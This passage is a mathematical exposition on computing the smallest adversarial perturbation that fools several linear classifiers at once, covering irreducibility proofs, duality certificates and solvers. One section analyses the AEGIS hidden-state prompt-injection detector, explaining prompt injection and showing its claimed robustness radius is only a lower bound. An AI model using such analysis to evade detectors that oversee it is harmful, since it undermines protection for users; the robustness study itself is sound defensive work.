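To rule out factors of degree 2 and 3, we count the factors of 5 in each term of the quintic. The coefficients 3, 25, 130, 350, 485 and 275 contain 0, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 factors of 5, respectively. The number v of factors of 5 in a root can be a fraction, just as √5 contains half of one. The 5-adic numbers, which measure size by divisibility by 5, make this precise. Substituting the root into the quintic gives terms with 5v, 2 + 4v, 1 + 3v, 2 + 2v, 1 + v and 2 factors of 5. These terms add up to zero, so at least two must tie for the smallest count, since otherwise nothing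 could cancel the term with the smallest count. This happens only for v = 1, where the last two terms tie, and for v = 1/4, where the terms with 5v and 1 + v tie.

The product of all five roots is 275/3, which contains two factors of 5. So one root has v = 1 and the other four have v = 1/4, since 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2. Over the 5-adic numbers, the quintic therefore splits into factors of degrees 1 and 4. For any factor with rational coefficients, the product of the roots is rational, so its v is a whole number. Such a factor must include all four roots with v = 1/4 or none of them. A proper factorisation would then isolate the remaining root and make it rational, which is impossible. The quintic is therefore irreducible, so 5 divides the size of its Galois group.

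**A cycle of three roots.** Replacing each coefficient by its remainder on division by 7 turns the quintic into

3t⁵ + 3t⁴ + 4t³ + 2t + 5 = 3(t − 4)²(t³ + 2t² + 6t + 2),

where both sides agree up to multiples of 7. Trying t = 0, 1, …, 6 in the cubic leaves the remainders 2, 4, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. None is zero, so the cubic doesn't factor modulo 7. The repeated factor (t − 4)² rules out the most common textbook shortcut, which requires distinct roots modulo 7. But the cubic shares no root with that factor, and Hensel's lemma then carries the split into a quadratic and a cubic over to the 7-adic numbers. The cubic is still irreducible there, and a symmetry that cycles its three roots belongs to the Galois group of the quintic.

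The size of the group is therefore a multiple of 15, so the group is not solvable and t cannot be written in radicals. The group also contains a symmetry that cycles all four quarter roots, and the only group of permutations of five roots that fits all of these facts is the full group of 120 permutations.

The example also rules out a general formula at p = 6 for any number of features d ≥ 3 and any number of constraints m ≥ 2. Such a formula would have to cover the example, because features that no member uses stay unchanged at the minimum, and extra constraints that the solution already satisfies don't affect it. The example is also the smallest possible. With two features, either one constraint determines r by the single-constraint formula, or two independent active constraints fix r at the point where two lines cross.

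Other optimisation problems also lose their formulas once several unknowns interact. *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) shows that the coefficients of the best straight-line approximation to √(1 + t²) can be written in radicals, but those of the best quadratic approximation can't, because the equations no longer separate. *Quantum-advantage resource of a two-mode Gaussian state* (2026) reports a convex problem whose optimal value has degree 12 and, for generic data, a Galois group containing every permutation of the twelve roots. Both results make it likely that the quintic is typical of joint problems with large even p, though neither paper treats those problems.

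Computing t is still not hard. The difference between the two sides of the equation increases steadily with t, and one step of Newton's method from t = 1.5 already gives 1.50061.

### How many critical points there are

The degree of the equation does measure how complicated an exact solution would be. To find it in general, let p be even, drop the inactive constraints, and let m now count the active ones, with independent normals. The points that satisfy Ar = b form a flat set with d − m free dimensions, which d − m free variables describe. On this set, the sum of the r_j^p is a polynomial of degree p in those variables. At a critical point its d − m partial derivatives vanish, and each is a polynomial of degree at most p − 1. Bézout's theorem says that a system with equally many equations and unknowns has at most as many isolated complex solutions as the product of the degrees. If there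 are finitely many critical points, their number is therefore at most

(p − 1)^(d−m).

Each coordinate of the minimiser is then a root of a polynomial of at most this degree, whose coefficients are rational functions of the data. In the example, d − m = 1, which gives degrees 1, 3 and 5 at p = 2, 4 and 6, as above. At p = 2 the bound is always 1, which is another way to see that the equations are linear. At p = 4, with a 32 × 32 colour image and five active members, the bound is 3^3067, which has 1,464 digits.

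When p is even, only one of these critical points is real, because the objective is strictly convex on the flat set. The complex ones don't affect a numerical search, but any polynomial equation for the solution must also hold for them.

Kubjas, Kuznetsova and Sodomaco (2021), in *Algebraic Degree of Optimization over a Variety*, also study this count for curved sets. Their p-norm distance degree is the number of complex critical points of the sum of (u_j − x_j)^p, where u is a general fixed point and x ranges over a set defined by polynomial equations. For m general linear equations in d dimensions, their upper bound is again (p − 1)^(d−m). For odd p, |u_j − x_j|^p is not a polynomial because its form depends on the sign of u_j − x_j, so they solve a separate problem for each pattern of signs, 2^(d−1) in all.

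Their examples show how much flat constraints simplify the problem. For p = 4, a line in the plane gives three critical points, one of them real. The ellipse x_1² + 4x_2² = 1 gives eight, all of them real when the fixed point is the centre. A search along a classifier's curved boundaries can therefore encounter several real critical points, most of which may not be the nearest boundary point.

Nie and Ranestad's general degree formula for polynomial optimisation also gives (p − 1)^(d−m) when the constraints are linear and the objective has degree p. Nie and Ranestad also treat p-th order cone programmes, which minimise a linear function under constraints that bound the ℓp norm of one linear expression by another. The joint problem can be written this way by minimising a new variable τ subject to τ ≥ ‖r‖p and Ar ≥ b. Their bound then becomes p(p − 1)^(d−m), with the extra factor p because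 p complex values of τ satisfy τ^p = Σ r_j^p for each critical r.

In one worked case with p = 4, four variables and a single cone constraint, the bound is 4 × 3³ = 108, and symbolic computation produced a polynomial of exactly that degree for one coordinate of the solution. The degree can evidently reach the bound even in very small problems. A joint problem with p = 4 and three free dimensions has the same bound.

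For p below 2, it is more useful to count solutions for the multipliers. If q is even, as at p = 4/3 where q = 4, the equations for the multipliers are polynomials of degree q − 1 in m unknowns, and Bézout's theorem allows at most (q − 1)^m isolated solutions. This bound depends on the number of members, not the number of pixels. With two active constraints, dividing one equation by the other gives a single equation of degree q − 1 for the ratio λ_2/λ_1. At p = 4/3 that equation is a cubic in any dimension, so Cardano's formula applies to two members even on large images. In the example, the cubic has the root λ_2/λ_1 = 4, and the smallest perturbation is exactly (1/63, 64/63, 125/63).

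### Cases that keep a formula

If the constraint normals are parallel and point the same way, so that a_i = c_i a with every c_i > 0, only the constraint with the largest b_i/c_i matters. This happens when the members rank all inputs in the same order and differ only in scale and threshold.

At the other extreme, the normals may have disjoint supports, which means that no two members use the same feature. Each member then has its own block of coordinates, and the smallest perturbation combines the separate solutions. Its size is the ℓp norm of the list of single-constraint distances, or

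(Σ_i (b_i/‖a_i‖q)^p)^(1/p)

when all the gaps are positive. Five such members with equal distances make the joint minimum 5 times as large as each distance at p = 1, 2.24 times at p = 2 and no larger at p = ∞.

A formula also exists when there are as many independent active constraints as dimensions, because no free dimension is left and r = A_S^(−1) b_S for every p. Few ensembles have the thousands of members this could require, but pixel bounds also count as constraints, and each pixel at its limit removes a free dimension. If exactly one free dimension remains and the signs of the r_j are known, the equation has degree at most p − 1 for a whole number p, so formulas exist up to p = 5.

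Sometimes only one constraint is active. We can check this by computing the smallest perturbation for the member with the largest single-constraint distance and testing it on the others. If it fools them all, it solves the joint problem, because no smaller perturbation fools the member it was computed for.

### The largest single-constraint distance as a lower bound

A perturbation that meets every constraint meets each of them separately, so the joint minimum is at least the largest single-constraint distance. In the three-feature example, this lower bound is within 2% of the joint minimum at every p in the table, but in other cases it can be far too low.

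Suppose p = 2 and two members have normals (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), each with a gap of 1. Both normals have length 1, so each member has distance 1. The first constraint requires r_1 ≥ 1. The second requires 0.6r_2 ≥ 1 + 0.8r_1. Since r_1 ≥ 1, the right side is at least 1.8, so r_2 ≥ 3. The smallest perturbation is therefore (1, 3), with size √10 ≈ 3.16.

When two constraints have normals that point in nearly opposite directions, a step along one normal makes the other constraint harder to meet. If both normals have length 1 and both gaps are 1, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that meets both constraints points midway between the normals and has size 1/cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between them. This size is 1.15 at 60 degrees, 2 at 120 degrees and 11.5 at 170 degrees. The distance for each constraint alone is 1 at every angle, so no function of those distances alone can give the joint minimum.

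A recent result on detecting prompt injection contradicts this. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AEGIS detector, which looks for such instructions in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. At each monitored layer l, AEGIS takes the dot product of the hidden state with a direction w_l of length 1 and compares the result with that layer's threshold. In its hard-voting mode, it raises an alarm when the dot product exceeds the threshold in at least Γ layers.

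The paper measures robustness against an adversary who wants a harmless input to raise a false alarm and can add a vector δ directly to the hidden states. The radius R_l is the Euclidean distance from layer l's hidden state to its threshold. According to the paper's proposition, the radius of the whole ensemble is exactly the Γ-th smallest of the R_l, an order statistic.

The setting matches the joint problem with p = 2. The proof and discussion both use a single δ for all layers, so fooling a given set of Γ layers requires w_l·δ ≥ R_l for every layer in the set. With two layers, Γ = 2, and the normals and gaps of the last example, the proposition gives a radius of 1, but the true radius is √10. The proposition also fails for a majority vote. If three layers have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and radii of 1, fooling any two of them requires a δ of size 2, but the order statistic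 is again 1.

The proof establishes only half of the claim, that the Γ-th smallest radius is a lower bound. If δ is shorter than this radius, it can cross the thresholds of at most Γ − 1 layers, so the detector raises no alarm and the guarantee that Chen and colleagues offer its users holds. Equality would need a δ of exactly that size that crosses Γ thresholds, and the proof doesn't construct one. Their remark that one vector can hardly line up with several different normals is a reason to expect a larger radius.

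The equality holds if all the directions w_l coincide. It also holds if the adversary can add a different vector at each layer and the size of the attack is the length of the longest vector, because each constraint then involves its own variable.

AEGIS uses soft voting by default, which has an exact formula even with a shared δ. The detector standardises each layer's score by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation σ_l, and adds the results. The total is linear in δ, so the adversary faces a single constraint with normal Σ_l w_l/σ_l. The exact radius is the amount by which the total falls short of the alarm threshold, divided by the Euclidean length of that normal.

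## How is the joint problem solved for linear classifiers?

The lack of a formula matters little in practice because the joint problem is convex, so standard software can compute the smallest perturbation to many digits for every p ≥ 1. The type of programme to be solved depends on the norm.

### The programme for each norm

For p = 1 and p = ∞, the software receives the linear programmes described earlier, whose auxiliary variables bound the size of the changes. For p = 2, squaring the norm gives a quadratic programme, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

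minimise ½(r_1² + … + r_d²) subject to Ar ≥ b.

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) also uses linear programmes for ℓ∞ and quadratic programmes for ℓ2, to compute the distance from an input to flat pieces of a network's decision boundary.

For any other p between 1 and ∞, the joint problem becomes a conic programme:

minimise τ subject to Ar ≥ b, |r_j|^p ≤ s_j τ^(p−1) for every j, and s_1 + … + s_d = τ,

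where τ and all the s_j are non-negative. Adding up the middle inequalities gives Σ|r_j|^p ≤ τ^(p−1) · τ = τ^p, so τ is at least ‖r‖p. Conversely, if τ = ‖r‖p > 0, then s_j = |r_j|^p/τ^(p−1) satisfies all the conditions. The s_j therefore divide the total size among the coordinates. In the earlier three-feature example at p = 6, the smallest perturbation is about (0.499, 1.499, 1.501), and its size of 1.684 splits into 0.001, 0.839 and 0.843. The first feature moves a third as far as the others but contributes less than a thousandth of the total.

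The triples (r_j, s_j, τ) that satisfy one of the middle inequalities form a power cone. This set is convex, and multiplying a triple by a positive number keeps it in the set. A 32 × 32 colour image needs 3,072 of these cones, but each involves only three numbers, so a solver can handle them easily.

### What an interior-point method does at each step

An interior-point method keeps r strictly inside the constraints and approaches the boundary gradually. Suppose the objective is a smooth convex function f(r), such as the one for p = 2. The method adds a barrier that grows without limit as any constraint becomes tight, and minimises

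f(r) − μ Σ_i log(a_i·r − b_i)

for a positive number μ. At each step it replaces this function by its quadratic approximation at the current r and solves a linear system for the minimiser of that approximation. It then moves towards that minimiser, stopping short if the full step would leave the interior. After one or a few steps it reduces μ and continues from where it is.

The barrier also bounds how far f is from its minimum. At the exact minimiser r for a given μ, the derivative of the barrier objective is zero, so the gradient of f equals Σ λ_i a_i with λ_i = μ/(a_i·r − b_i). This r then minimises f(s) − Σ λ_i(a_i·s − b_i) over all s, and the minimum is f(r) − mμ because each of the m terms in the sum equals μ. For any s that meets the constraints, f(s) is at least f(r) − mμ. With five members and μ = 10⁻⁹, f(r) is therefore within 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the minimum.

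For conic programmes, the solver replaces the logarithm of a linear expression with a barrier for each cone, but otherwise takes the same steps. Most of the computation goes into solving the linear system. Each pixel's variables interact with those of other pixels only through the members' constraints and a few shared quantities such as τ, so the solver can eliminate the pixel variables, leaving a system only slightly larger than m × m. Forming this system takes roughly m²d multiplications, or about 77,000 for m = 5 members and d = 3,072 pixel values.

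The same methods are less well regarded in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a sparse signal from a limited number of measurements by ℓ1 minimisation. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that the matrices there are often dense, with about a million columns, and that factorising them takes too much computation to be practical. It recommends algorithms designed for ℓ1 minimisation instead. An ensemble of a few linear classifiers gives a matrix with few rows, so this difficulty doesn't arise unless an attacker wants one perturbation to work for thousands of inputs or classifiers.

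### Power cones in software

In *Convergence Rates for ℓp Norm Minimization in Convex Vector Optimization*, Alshahrani (2026) names MOSEK and SCS as solvers that accept power cones directly. The modelling tool CVX generates the cones automatically when the user types an ℓp norm. Alshahrani used CVX to find nearest points for six values of p from 1.25 to 8, but only in two and three dimensions, so the experiments give little evidence about images.

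Some solvers accept only second-order cones, which bound a Euclidean length. The condition x² ≤ yz with y and z non-negative is a second-order cone after a rotation, and a chain of such conditions can express any rational p. At p = 4, one extra variable y_j for each coordinate is enough:

r_j² ≤ τy_j and y_j² ≤ τs_j.

Squaring the first condition and using the second gives r_j⁴ ≤ τ³s_j, as required. At p = 6, two extra variables and three conditions work:

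r_j² ≤ τy_j, y_j² ≤ τz_j and z_j² ≤ y_j s_j.

The last two imply y_j³ ≤ τ²s_j, and cubing the first then gives r_j⁶ ≤ τ⁵s_j. For p = k/l in lowest terms, *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* (Blanco, Magron and Martínez-Antón, 2025) gives a construction with ⌈log₂ k⌉ conditions per coordinate. At p = 6, a colour image needs 9,216 cones. At p = 2.37, or 237/100, each coordinate needs eight conditions, so a solver with native power cones is more convenient.

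### The dual problem and its certificates

A perturbation that meets all the constraints gives an upper bound on the minimum. To get a lower bound, choose a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each member and add up the constraints with these weights. Any r that satisfies Ar ≥ b also satisfies the single constraint

(Aᵀλ)·r ≥ bᵀλ,

and the single-constraint formula then gives ‖r‖p ≥ bᵀλ/‖Aᵀλ‖q whenever Aᵀλ is not zero and bᵀλ is positive. Looking for the best such bound, with λ scaled so that the denominator is at most 1, gives the dual problem:

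maximise bᵀλ subject to λ ≥ 0 and ‖Aᵀλ‖q ≤ 1.

Every λ that meets these conditions is a certificate. Anyone can check it with one matrix–vector product, without trusting the solver that produced it.

The lower bound from the best certificate equals the norm of the smallest perturbation. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, let λ be the multipliers from the optimality conditions and let u = Aᵀλ, so that r_j = sign(u_j)|u_j|^(q−1). Then r·u = ‖u‖q^q. Because λ_i is zero for every inactive constraint, r·u also equals bᵀλ, so the bound is ‖u‖q^(q−1). The norm of r has the same value because (q − 1)p = q. For p = 1 and p = ∞, linear programming duality gives the same equality.

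The joint minimum is therefore the largest single-constraint distance among all non-negatively weighted combinations of the members. The earlier lower bound, the largest distance for an individual member, covers only the combinations with a single non-zero weight. At p = 2, it was far too low for two members with normals (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) and gaps of 1, where each distance is 1 but the minimum is √10. Equal weights give the correct minimum in this case, since the sum of the two constraints has normal (0.2, 0.6) and gap 2, and its distance is 2/√0.4 = √10.

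The dual has only m unknowns, however many pixels there are. Five members and a colour image give five unknowns, and evaluating the bound takes about 15,000 multiplications. Pixel limits would add 6,144 rows to A, but the number of unknowns can stay at m if the limits remain separate from the other constraints. For p strictly between 1 and ∞ and any λ ≥ 0, ‖r‖p^p/p is at least

bᵀλ + Σ_j (the minimum of |r_j|^p/p − u_j r_j for r_j between −x_j and 1 − x_j).

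Each minimum has an explicit solution, which is the unrestricted value sign(u_j)|u_j|^(q−1) clipped to the permitted range.

A dual vector can also prove that no perturbation works. If λ ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀλ = 0 and bᵀλ > 0, adding the constraints with weights λ gives 0 ≥ bᵀλ, which is impossible. For example, λ = (1, 1) is such a vector for two members with opposite normals and positive gaps. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever Ar ≥ b has no solution.

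### The three-feature example at p = 6

The constraints of the example are r_1 + r_3 ≥ 2 and r_2 + r_3 ≥ 3. The dual exponent is 6/5, and Aᵀλ = (λ_1, λ_2, λ_1 + λ_2), so the lower bound is

(2λ_1 + 3λ_2) / (λ_1^1.2 + λ_2^1.2 + (λ_1 + λ_2)^1.2)^(5/6).

| Weights (λ_1, λ_2) | Lower bound on the size |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.122 |
| (1, 1) | 1.484 |
| (0, 1) | 1.683693 |
| (1, 243) | 1.683884 |

The weights in the last row come from the perturbation (0.5, 1.5, 1.5), one of the minimisers at p = ∞. The optimality conditions at p = 6 make λ_1 and λ_2 equal to r_1⁵ and r_2⁵, so this perturbation gives weights in the ratio 0.5⁵ to 1.5⁵, or 1 to 243. It also satisfies both constraints and has an ℓ6 norm of less than 1.683886, so the minimum lies between 1.683884 and 1.683886.

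### What exact computation costs

Numerical solvers stop at a chosen accuracy. Blanco and colleagues instead study how many arithmetic operations an exact algorithm needs to decide whether linear constraints have a solution in a p-order cone. This cone is the set of pairs (r, τ) with ‖r‖p ≤ τ. One of their applications is minimising ‖r‖p under linear inequalities, which is the joint problem.

For p = k/l in lowest terms, m constraints and d coordinates, their bound is the smaller of

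(k(m + d))^O(d) and m(kd)^O(d²),

where O(d) means at most a constant times d. To find the minimum to within 2^(−N), they combine this test with a binary search, which multiplies the count by N plus the number of bits in the largest coefficient. This improves on their bound for rewriting the cones as semidefinite constraints, whose exponent grows with (d log k)². For p = 2, the exponent grows only with the smaller of m and d.

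The bound is also much better when the dual exponent q is an even number k, so that p = k/(k − 1), as at p = 4/3. The proof uses duality to replace the d coordinates with m weights. One version of the bound is (mk)^O(m), whose exponent doesn't grow with d. The same contrast appeared in the earlier count of complex solutions.

With thousands of pixels, the general bounds are too large to be useful. They are upper limits on the worst-case work, so they don't rule out a faster exact algorithm. The worst case includes sets of constraints that only just fail to have a solution. Blanco and colleagues prove a positive lower bound on the smallest possible violation, but the number of digits in that bound grows exponentially with the dimension. An attacker who needs six correct digits doesn't have to resolve such cases.

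### Newton's method on the dual

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, it is convenient to move the norm in the dual from the constraint to the objective:

maximise g(λ) = bᵀλ − ‖Aᵀλ‖q^q/q subject to λ ≥ 0.

The function g is concave, and its gradient is b − Ar(λ), where r(λ) is the perturbation with r_j = sign(u_j)|u_j|^(q−1) and u = Aᵀλ. Setting the gradient to zero for the members with positive weight gives the equations for the multipliers from the optimality conditions. Newton's method linearises these equations at the current λ and solves the resulting system. Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of Ar(λ), is

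(q − 1) A D Aᵀ, where D is diagonal with entries |u_j|^(q−2).

This matrix is only m × m. Near a solution where no u_j is zero and the active normals are linearly independent, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. Farther away, a full step can fail. In the three-feature example at p = 6, a full step from λ = (1, 1) leads to (−0.68, 4.32), which is not allowed because the first weight is negative. A practical version therefore shortens the step until g increases enough and no weight is negative, and it fixes a weight at zero when its constraint is inactive.

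A more serious problem occurs when the members' contributions to some coordinate j cancel, making u_j zero. If p > 2, then q < 2 and the entry |u_j|^(q−2) becomes infinite. If p < 2, the entry becomes zero, so coordinate j no longer contributes to the Jacobian, which may then not be invertible.

A small example shows the effect on Newton's method. Two members have normals (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and gaps of 1, and the smallest perturbation is (0, 1) for every such p. The weights are equal at the solution, so u_1 = λ_1 − λ_2 = 0. One of the equations reduces to sign(u_1)|u_1|^(q−1) = 0, so a full Newton step multiplies u_1 by 2 − p. At p = 6 this factor is −4, so the error changes sign and quadruples at each step. At p = 3 it is −1, so the error changes sign at each step without shrinking. At p = 1.1 it is 0.9, so each additional correct digit of u_1 takes about 22 steps.

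*An homotopy method for ℓp regression provably beyond self-concordance* (Bubeck, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) describes the corresponding difficulty for the norm itself. The second derivative of |s|^p at zero doesn't exist for p < 2 and equals zero for p > 2. The dual replaces p with q, which swaps the two cases, so switching to the dual doesn't remove the difficulty.

### Reweighted least squares

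Another approach turns the ℓp problem into a sequence of ℓ2 problems. Suppose we know which constraints are active, so that they become equations Ar = b with linearly independent rows. With w_j = |r_j|^(p−2), the optimality conditions read

w_j r_j = u_j for every j.

If the weights w_j were constants, these would be the conditions for minimising Σ w_j r_j² subject to Ar = b. Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) computes the weights from the current r, solves that weighted problem, and repeats. With W for the diagonal matrix of weights, the update is

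r ← W⁻¹Aᵀ(A W⁻¹ Aᵀ)⁻¹ b.

The usual starting point is the ℓ2 solution, where all the weights are 1. For p > 2, a coordinate with a large change gets a large weight, so changes to it are penalized more heavily in the next round. For p < 2, small changes get the large weights. A coordinate that reaches exactly zero then has an infinite weight and stays at zero in every later round, even if it is nonzero in the true solution.

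If the iteration converges to a point with no zero coordinates, that point is the minimiser, but it doesn't always converge. Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019), in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*, report that the plain version is reliable in practice for p between 1.5 and 3 and often diverges from about p = 3.5. *Fast Algorithms for ℓp-Regression* (2022) states that convergence is guaranteed in the same range. But the proof by Osborne that Adil and colleagues cite only covers starting points close enough to the solution, and it doesn't bound the number of steps.

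Comparing IRLS with Newton's method explains the limit at p = 3. The matrix of second derivatives of ‖r‖p^p/p is (p − 1)W, while IRLS uses W, so the IRLS step is p − 1 times as long as the Newton step. Near a solution with no zero coordinates, the Newton step removes almost all of the error. The IRLS step therefore multiplies the error by about −(p − 2), which shrinks it for p < 3 and enlarges it for p > 3.

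In the three-feature example, r = (2 − t, 3 − t, t), and one step at p = 6 replaces t by (2w_1 + 3w_2)/(w_1 + w_2 + w_3). Starting from the ℓ2 solution, the plain version gives

t = 1.667, 0.873, 2.852, 0.016, 2.837, …

and continues to jump between values near 0.02 and 2.84. The correct value is 1.50061. Taking only a fifth of each step, which is the fraction 1/(p − 1), gives 1.508 and then 1.50061.

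Shortening the step in this way makes the method equivalent to Newton's method on the original problem, which works well near the solution but may not from further away. Adil and colleagues proved a bound for any starting point that the algorithm can produce, with a version called p-IRLS for p ≥ 2. The algorithm keeps a number i, which is never less than the amount by which ‖r‖p^p exceeds its minimum, divided by 16p. In the notation used here, it looks for a change Δ that

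minimises Σ (w_j + s)Δ_j² subject to AΔ = 0 and g·Δ = i/2,

where g is the gradient of ‖r‖p^p and s = ½(i/d)^((p−2)/p). The padding s prevents a coordinate near zero from having almost no weight, which would let it move almost freely. A line search then finds the multiple α for which r − αΔ has the smallest ℓp norm, so the norm never increases. Finally, the algorithm checks whether the step achieved as much as i suggests it should. If not, it halves i, which also reduces the padding.

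The number of iterations is at most a constant times

p^3.5 d^((p−2)/(2p−2)) log(d/ε)

for a result whose ‖r‖p^p is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. In tests on random regression problems with matrices of size 1000 × 850, Adil and colleagues' Matlab code needed 60 to 80 iterations and at most 2.5 seconds, even at p = 50 and ε = 10⁻⁸. It was 10 to 50 times faster than CVX. The number of iterations hardly changed with the size of the problem, so the bound seems pessimistic.

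### Faster methods for p-norm regression

Minimising ‖r‖p subject to Ar = b is a form of ℓp regression. Much of the theory concerns how many linear systems an algorithm must solve. The table gives the power of d in each bound for p > 2, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on p.

| Method | Power of d | At p = 6 | As p grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
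| p-IRLS | (p − 2)/(2p − 2) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Homotopy | (p − 2)/(2p) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Iterative refinement | (p − 2)/(3p − 2) | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Bubeck and colleagues showed that standard interior-point theory can't do much better than the first row. That theory bounds the number of steps by the square root of a parameter of the barrier. They proved that for every p other than 2, any symmetric barrier of the standard type for the ℓp ball has a parameter of at least roughly d.

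Their homotopy method avoids the barrier by smoothing the norm near zero. It replaces |s|^p with a quadratic for |s| ≤ t and adds a constant outside this interval so that the pieces join. When t is large enough, every coordinate lies in the quadratic part and the problem is ordinary least squares. The method then repeatedly multiplies t by 1 − 1/(2p), starting each phase from the previous solution. At p = 6, halving t takes about eight phases. An older homotopy method gradually increases p from 2 and runs IRLS at each value. According to Adil and colleagues, it works better in practice than plain IRLS, but they know of no proof that it converges.

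Iterative refinement approximates the change in ‖r‖p^p from a step Δ by a linear term, a weighted quadratic term and a multiple of ‖Δ‖p^p. Each step needs to optimise this approximation only to within a constant factor, because that is enough to remove a fixed fraction of the remaining excess over the optimum. The bound therefore depends only logarithmically on the accuracy ε. The version with the best bound was impractical because it relies on complicated subroutines and parameters that need tuning.

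Ene, Nguyen and Vladu (2025), in *Improved ℓp Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares*, reached the bound in the last row with a simpler reweighting scheme. For p > 2, they treat the weights as dual variables. For any non-negative weights that are not all zero, Hölder's inequality gives

Σ w_j r_j² ≤ ‖w‖_(p/(p−2)) ‖r‖p².

Minimizing the left-hand side subject to Ar = b and dividing by the norm of w therefore gives a lower bound on the squared minimum. This takes one weighted least-squares solve, which also produces a candidate r. The simplest version of their algorithm starts with a guess for the minimum and increases the weights of coordinates that are too large for that guess, until it finds a small enough r or proves that the guess was too low. For high accuracy, they use iterative refinement and solve its approximate problems with a similar scheme.

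On six real regression datasets at p = 8 and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, Ene and colleagues' algorithm took 36 to 42 iterations, compared with 44 to 50 for p-IRLS. On the largest, with 1.8 million rows and 11 columns, it took 15.7 seconds and p-IRLS took 32. On smaller synthetic problems, CVX usually needed fewer iterations but was much slower. For p < 2, they solve the dual with their p > 2 algorithm and recover r from the powers of Aᵀλ. A small least-squares correction then removes any remaining error in Ar = b. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) gave an algorithm of this general type for several regression problems at once.

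These bounds matter less for a small ensemble than for large regression problems. With d = 3,072 pixel values and p = 6, the factor that depends on d falls from about 55 for interior-point methods to about 7 for iterative refinement, but the omitted factor p² alone is 36. The algorithms also assume equations, while the joint problem has inequalities. One can try every set of active constraints for five members, as at p = 2, but not for thousands of pixel limits, where a conic solver or the dual with clipping is a better choice.

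### When a general-purpose optimiser is enough

General tools can also solve the joint problem for p strictly between 1 and ∞. SLSQP, a routine in the Python library SciPy, solves a sequence of small quadratic problems. It stores a dense d × d matrix, and its work per step grows as d³, so it suits problems with up to a few hundred features. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d³ is about 29 billion. IPOPT, an open-source interior-point solver for smooth problems, can exploit zeros in its matrices, so it can handle many more variables. Either tool can also solve the dual problem for a small ensemble, which has only a few unknowns and the constraint λ ≥ 0.

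The starting point matters when p > 2. At r = 0, the first and second derivatives of ‖r‖_p^p are zero, so they give the solver no information about the objective. The ℓ2 solution is a better starting point and takes little time to compute. Adil and colleagues warn against using only gradients when p > 2, because the gradient becomes very small near the optimum.

At p = 1 and p = ∞, these tools may fail if they receive the norm directly, because they assume smooth functions and the solutions tend to lie at kinks. The gradient of ‖r‖∞ involves only the coordinate with the largest magnitude. At (0.5, 1.5, 1.5), two coordinates tie, and a tiny step can switch the gradient from one to the other. This makes the solver's curvature estimates useless, and it may stop too early. For ‖r‖1, the derivative with respect to r_j jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The solver can overshoot zero repeatedly and return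 tiny changes in thousands of pixels that the true solution leaves unchanged. The linear programmes with auxiliary variables remove the kinks, and a linear programming solver handles these programmes reliably.

A large finite p is a poor substitute for p = ∞. The ℓp norm of a vector can be up to d^(1/p) times its ℓ∞ norm, a factor of 1.17 for a colour image at p = 50. The ℓ50 minimiser may therefore have an ℓ∞ norm up to 17% above the minimum, and guaranteeing an error below 1% requires p to be about 800. Powers that high easily overflow or underflow unless the program first divides r by its largest absolute entry.

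## What changes when the attacker may choose which members to fool?

The solvers described so far require a fixed list of constraints. Against a majority vote, each group of members that the attacker could fool gives a different list. With five linear members, there are only the ten small problems counted earlier, but with twenty-five, a majority is thirteen and there are 5,200,300 such groups. At 10 milliseconds per problem, solving them all would take more than 14 hours for a single input. Larger groups need not be checked separately, because a perturbation that fools fourteen members also fools every group of thirteen among them.

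The attacker often doesn't have to check every group of members. Once a perturbation of size s changes the vote, the attacker can skip any group whose largest single-constraint distance or dual bound exceeds s, because fooling that group would take a larger perturbation. If all the members have similar distances, comparing those distances with s rules out almost no groups.

The same difficulty arises when the system draws one member at random for each input, choosing member i with probability π_i. The attacker then wants to maximise the total probability of the members that answer wrongly, within a budget ε. Any subset of members may be the best target.

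### Regions where every prediction is fixed

With m members and C classes, there are C^m possible lists of predictions. Perdomo and Singer use these lists to divide the input space into regions. Within a region, every member's prediction is constant, so the expected loss, which is the probability that the drawn member is wrong, is constant too. The attacker therefore needs to check only one reachable point in each region.

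If the members are linear, each region is an intersection of half-spaces with m(C − 1) rows, and the smallest perturbation that leads into it solves a joint problem. Perdomo and Singer compute the exact best response to given probabilities π_i by solving one quadratic programme per region. They discard the regions whose nearest point lies beyond the budget and pick the remaining region with the highest loss. With five members and three classes, they must solve 243 programmes, each with ten rows plus the pixel bounds. For a fixed number of members, the number of programmes doesn't grow with the number of pixels d, so the total work is polynomial in d. The work grows exponentially with the number of members, and twenty-five two-class members give 33.6 million regions.

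### Is the search really hard?

Perdomo and Singer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a perturbation within the budget gives a loss of exactly B, even for two-class linear members. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Their proof encodes Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers π_1, …, π_m add up to B. Member i depends only on coordinate i, and the input is the origin, which lies on every member's boundary. A tiny perturbation can therefore fool any chosen set of members by giving each coordinate the right sign, so a loss of exactly B is possible if and only if some subset adds up to B.

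An attacker, however, wants the largest loss, not a prescribed one. In this construction, a tiny increase in every coordinate fools all the members at once, so the largest loss is trivial to find. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Perdomo and Singer's conclusion that computing a best response is hard.

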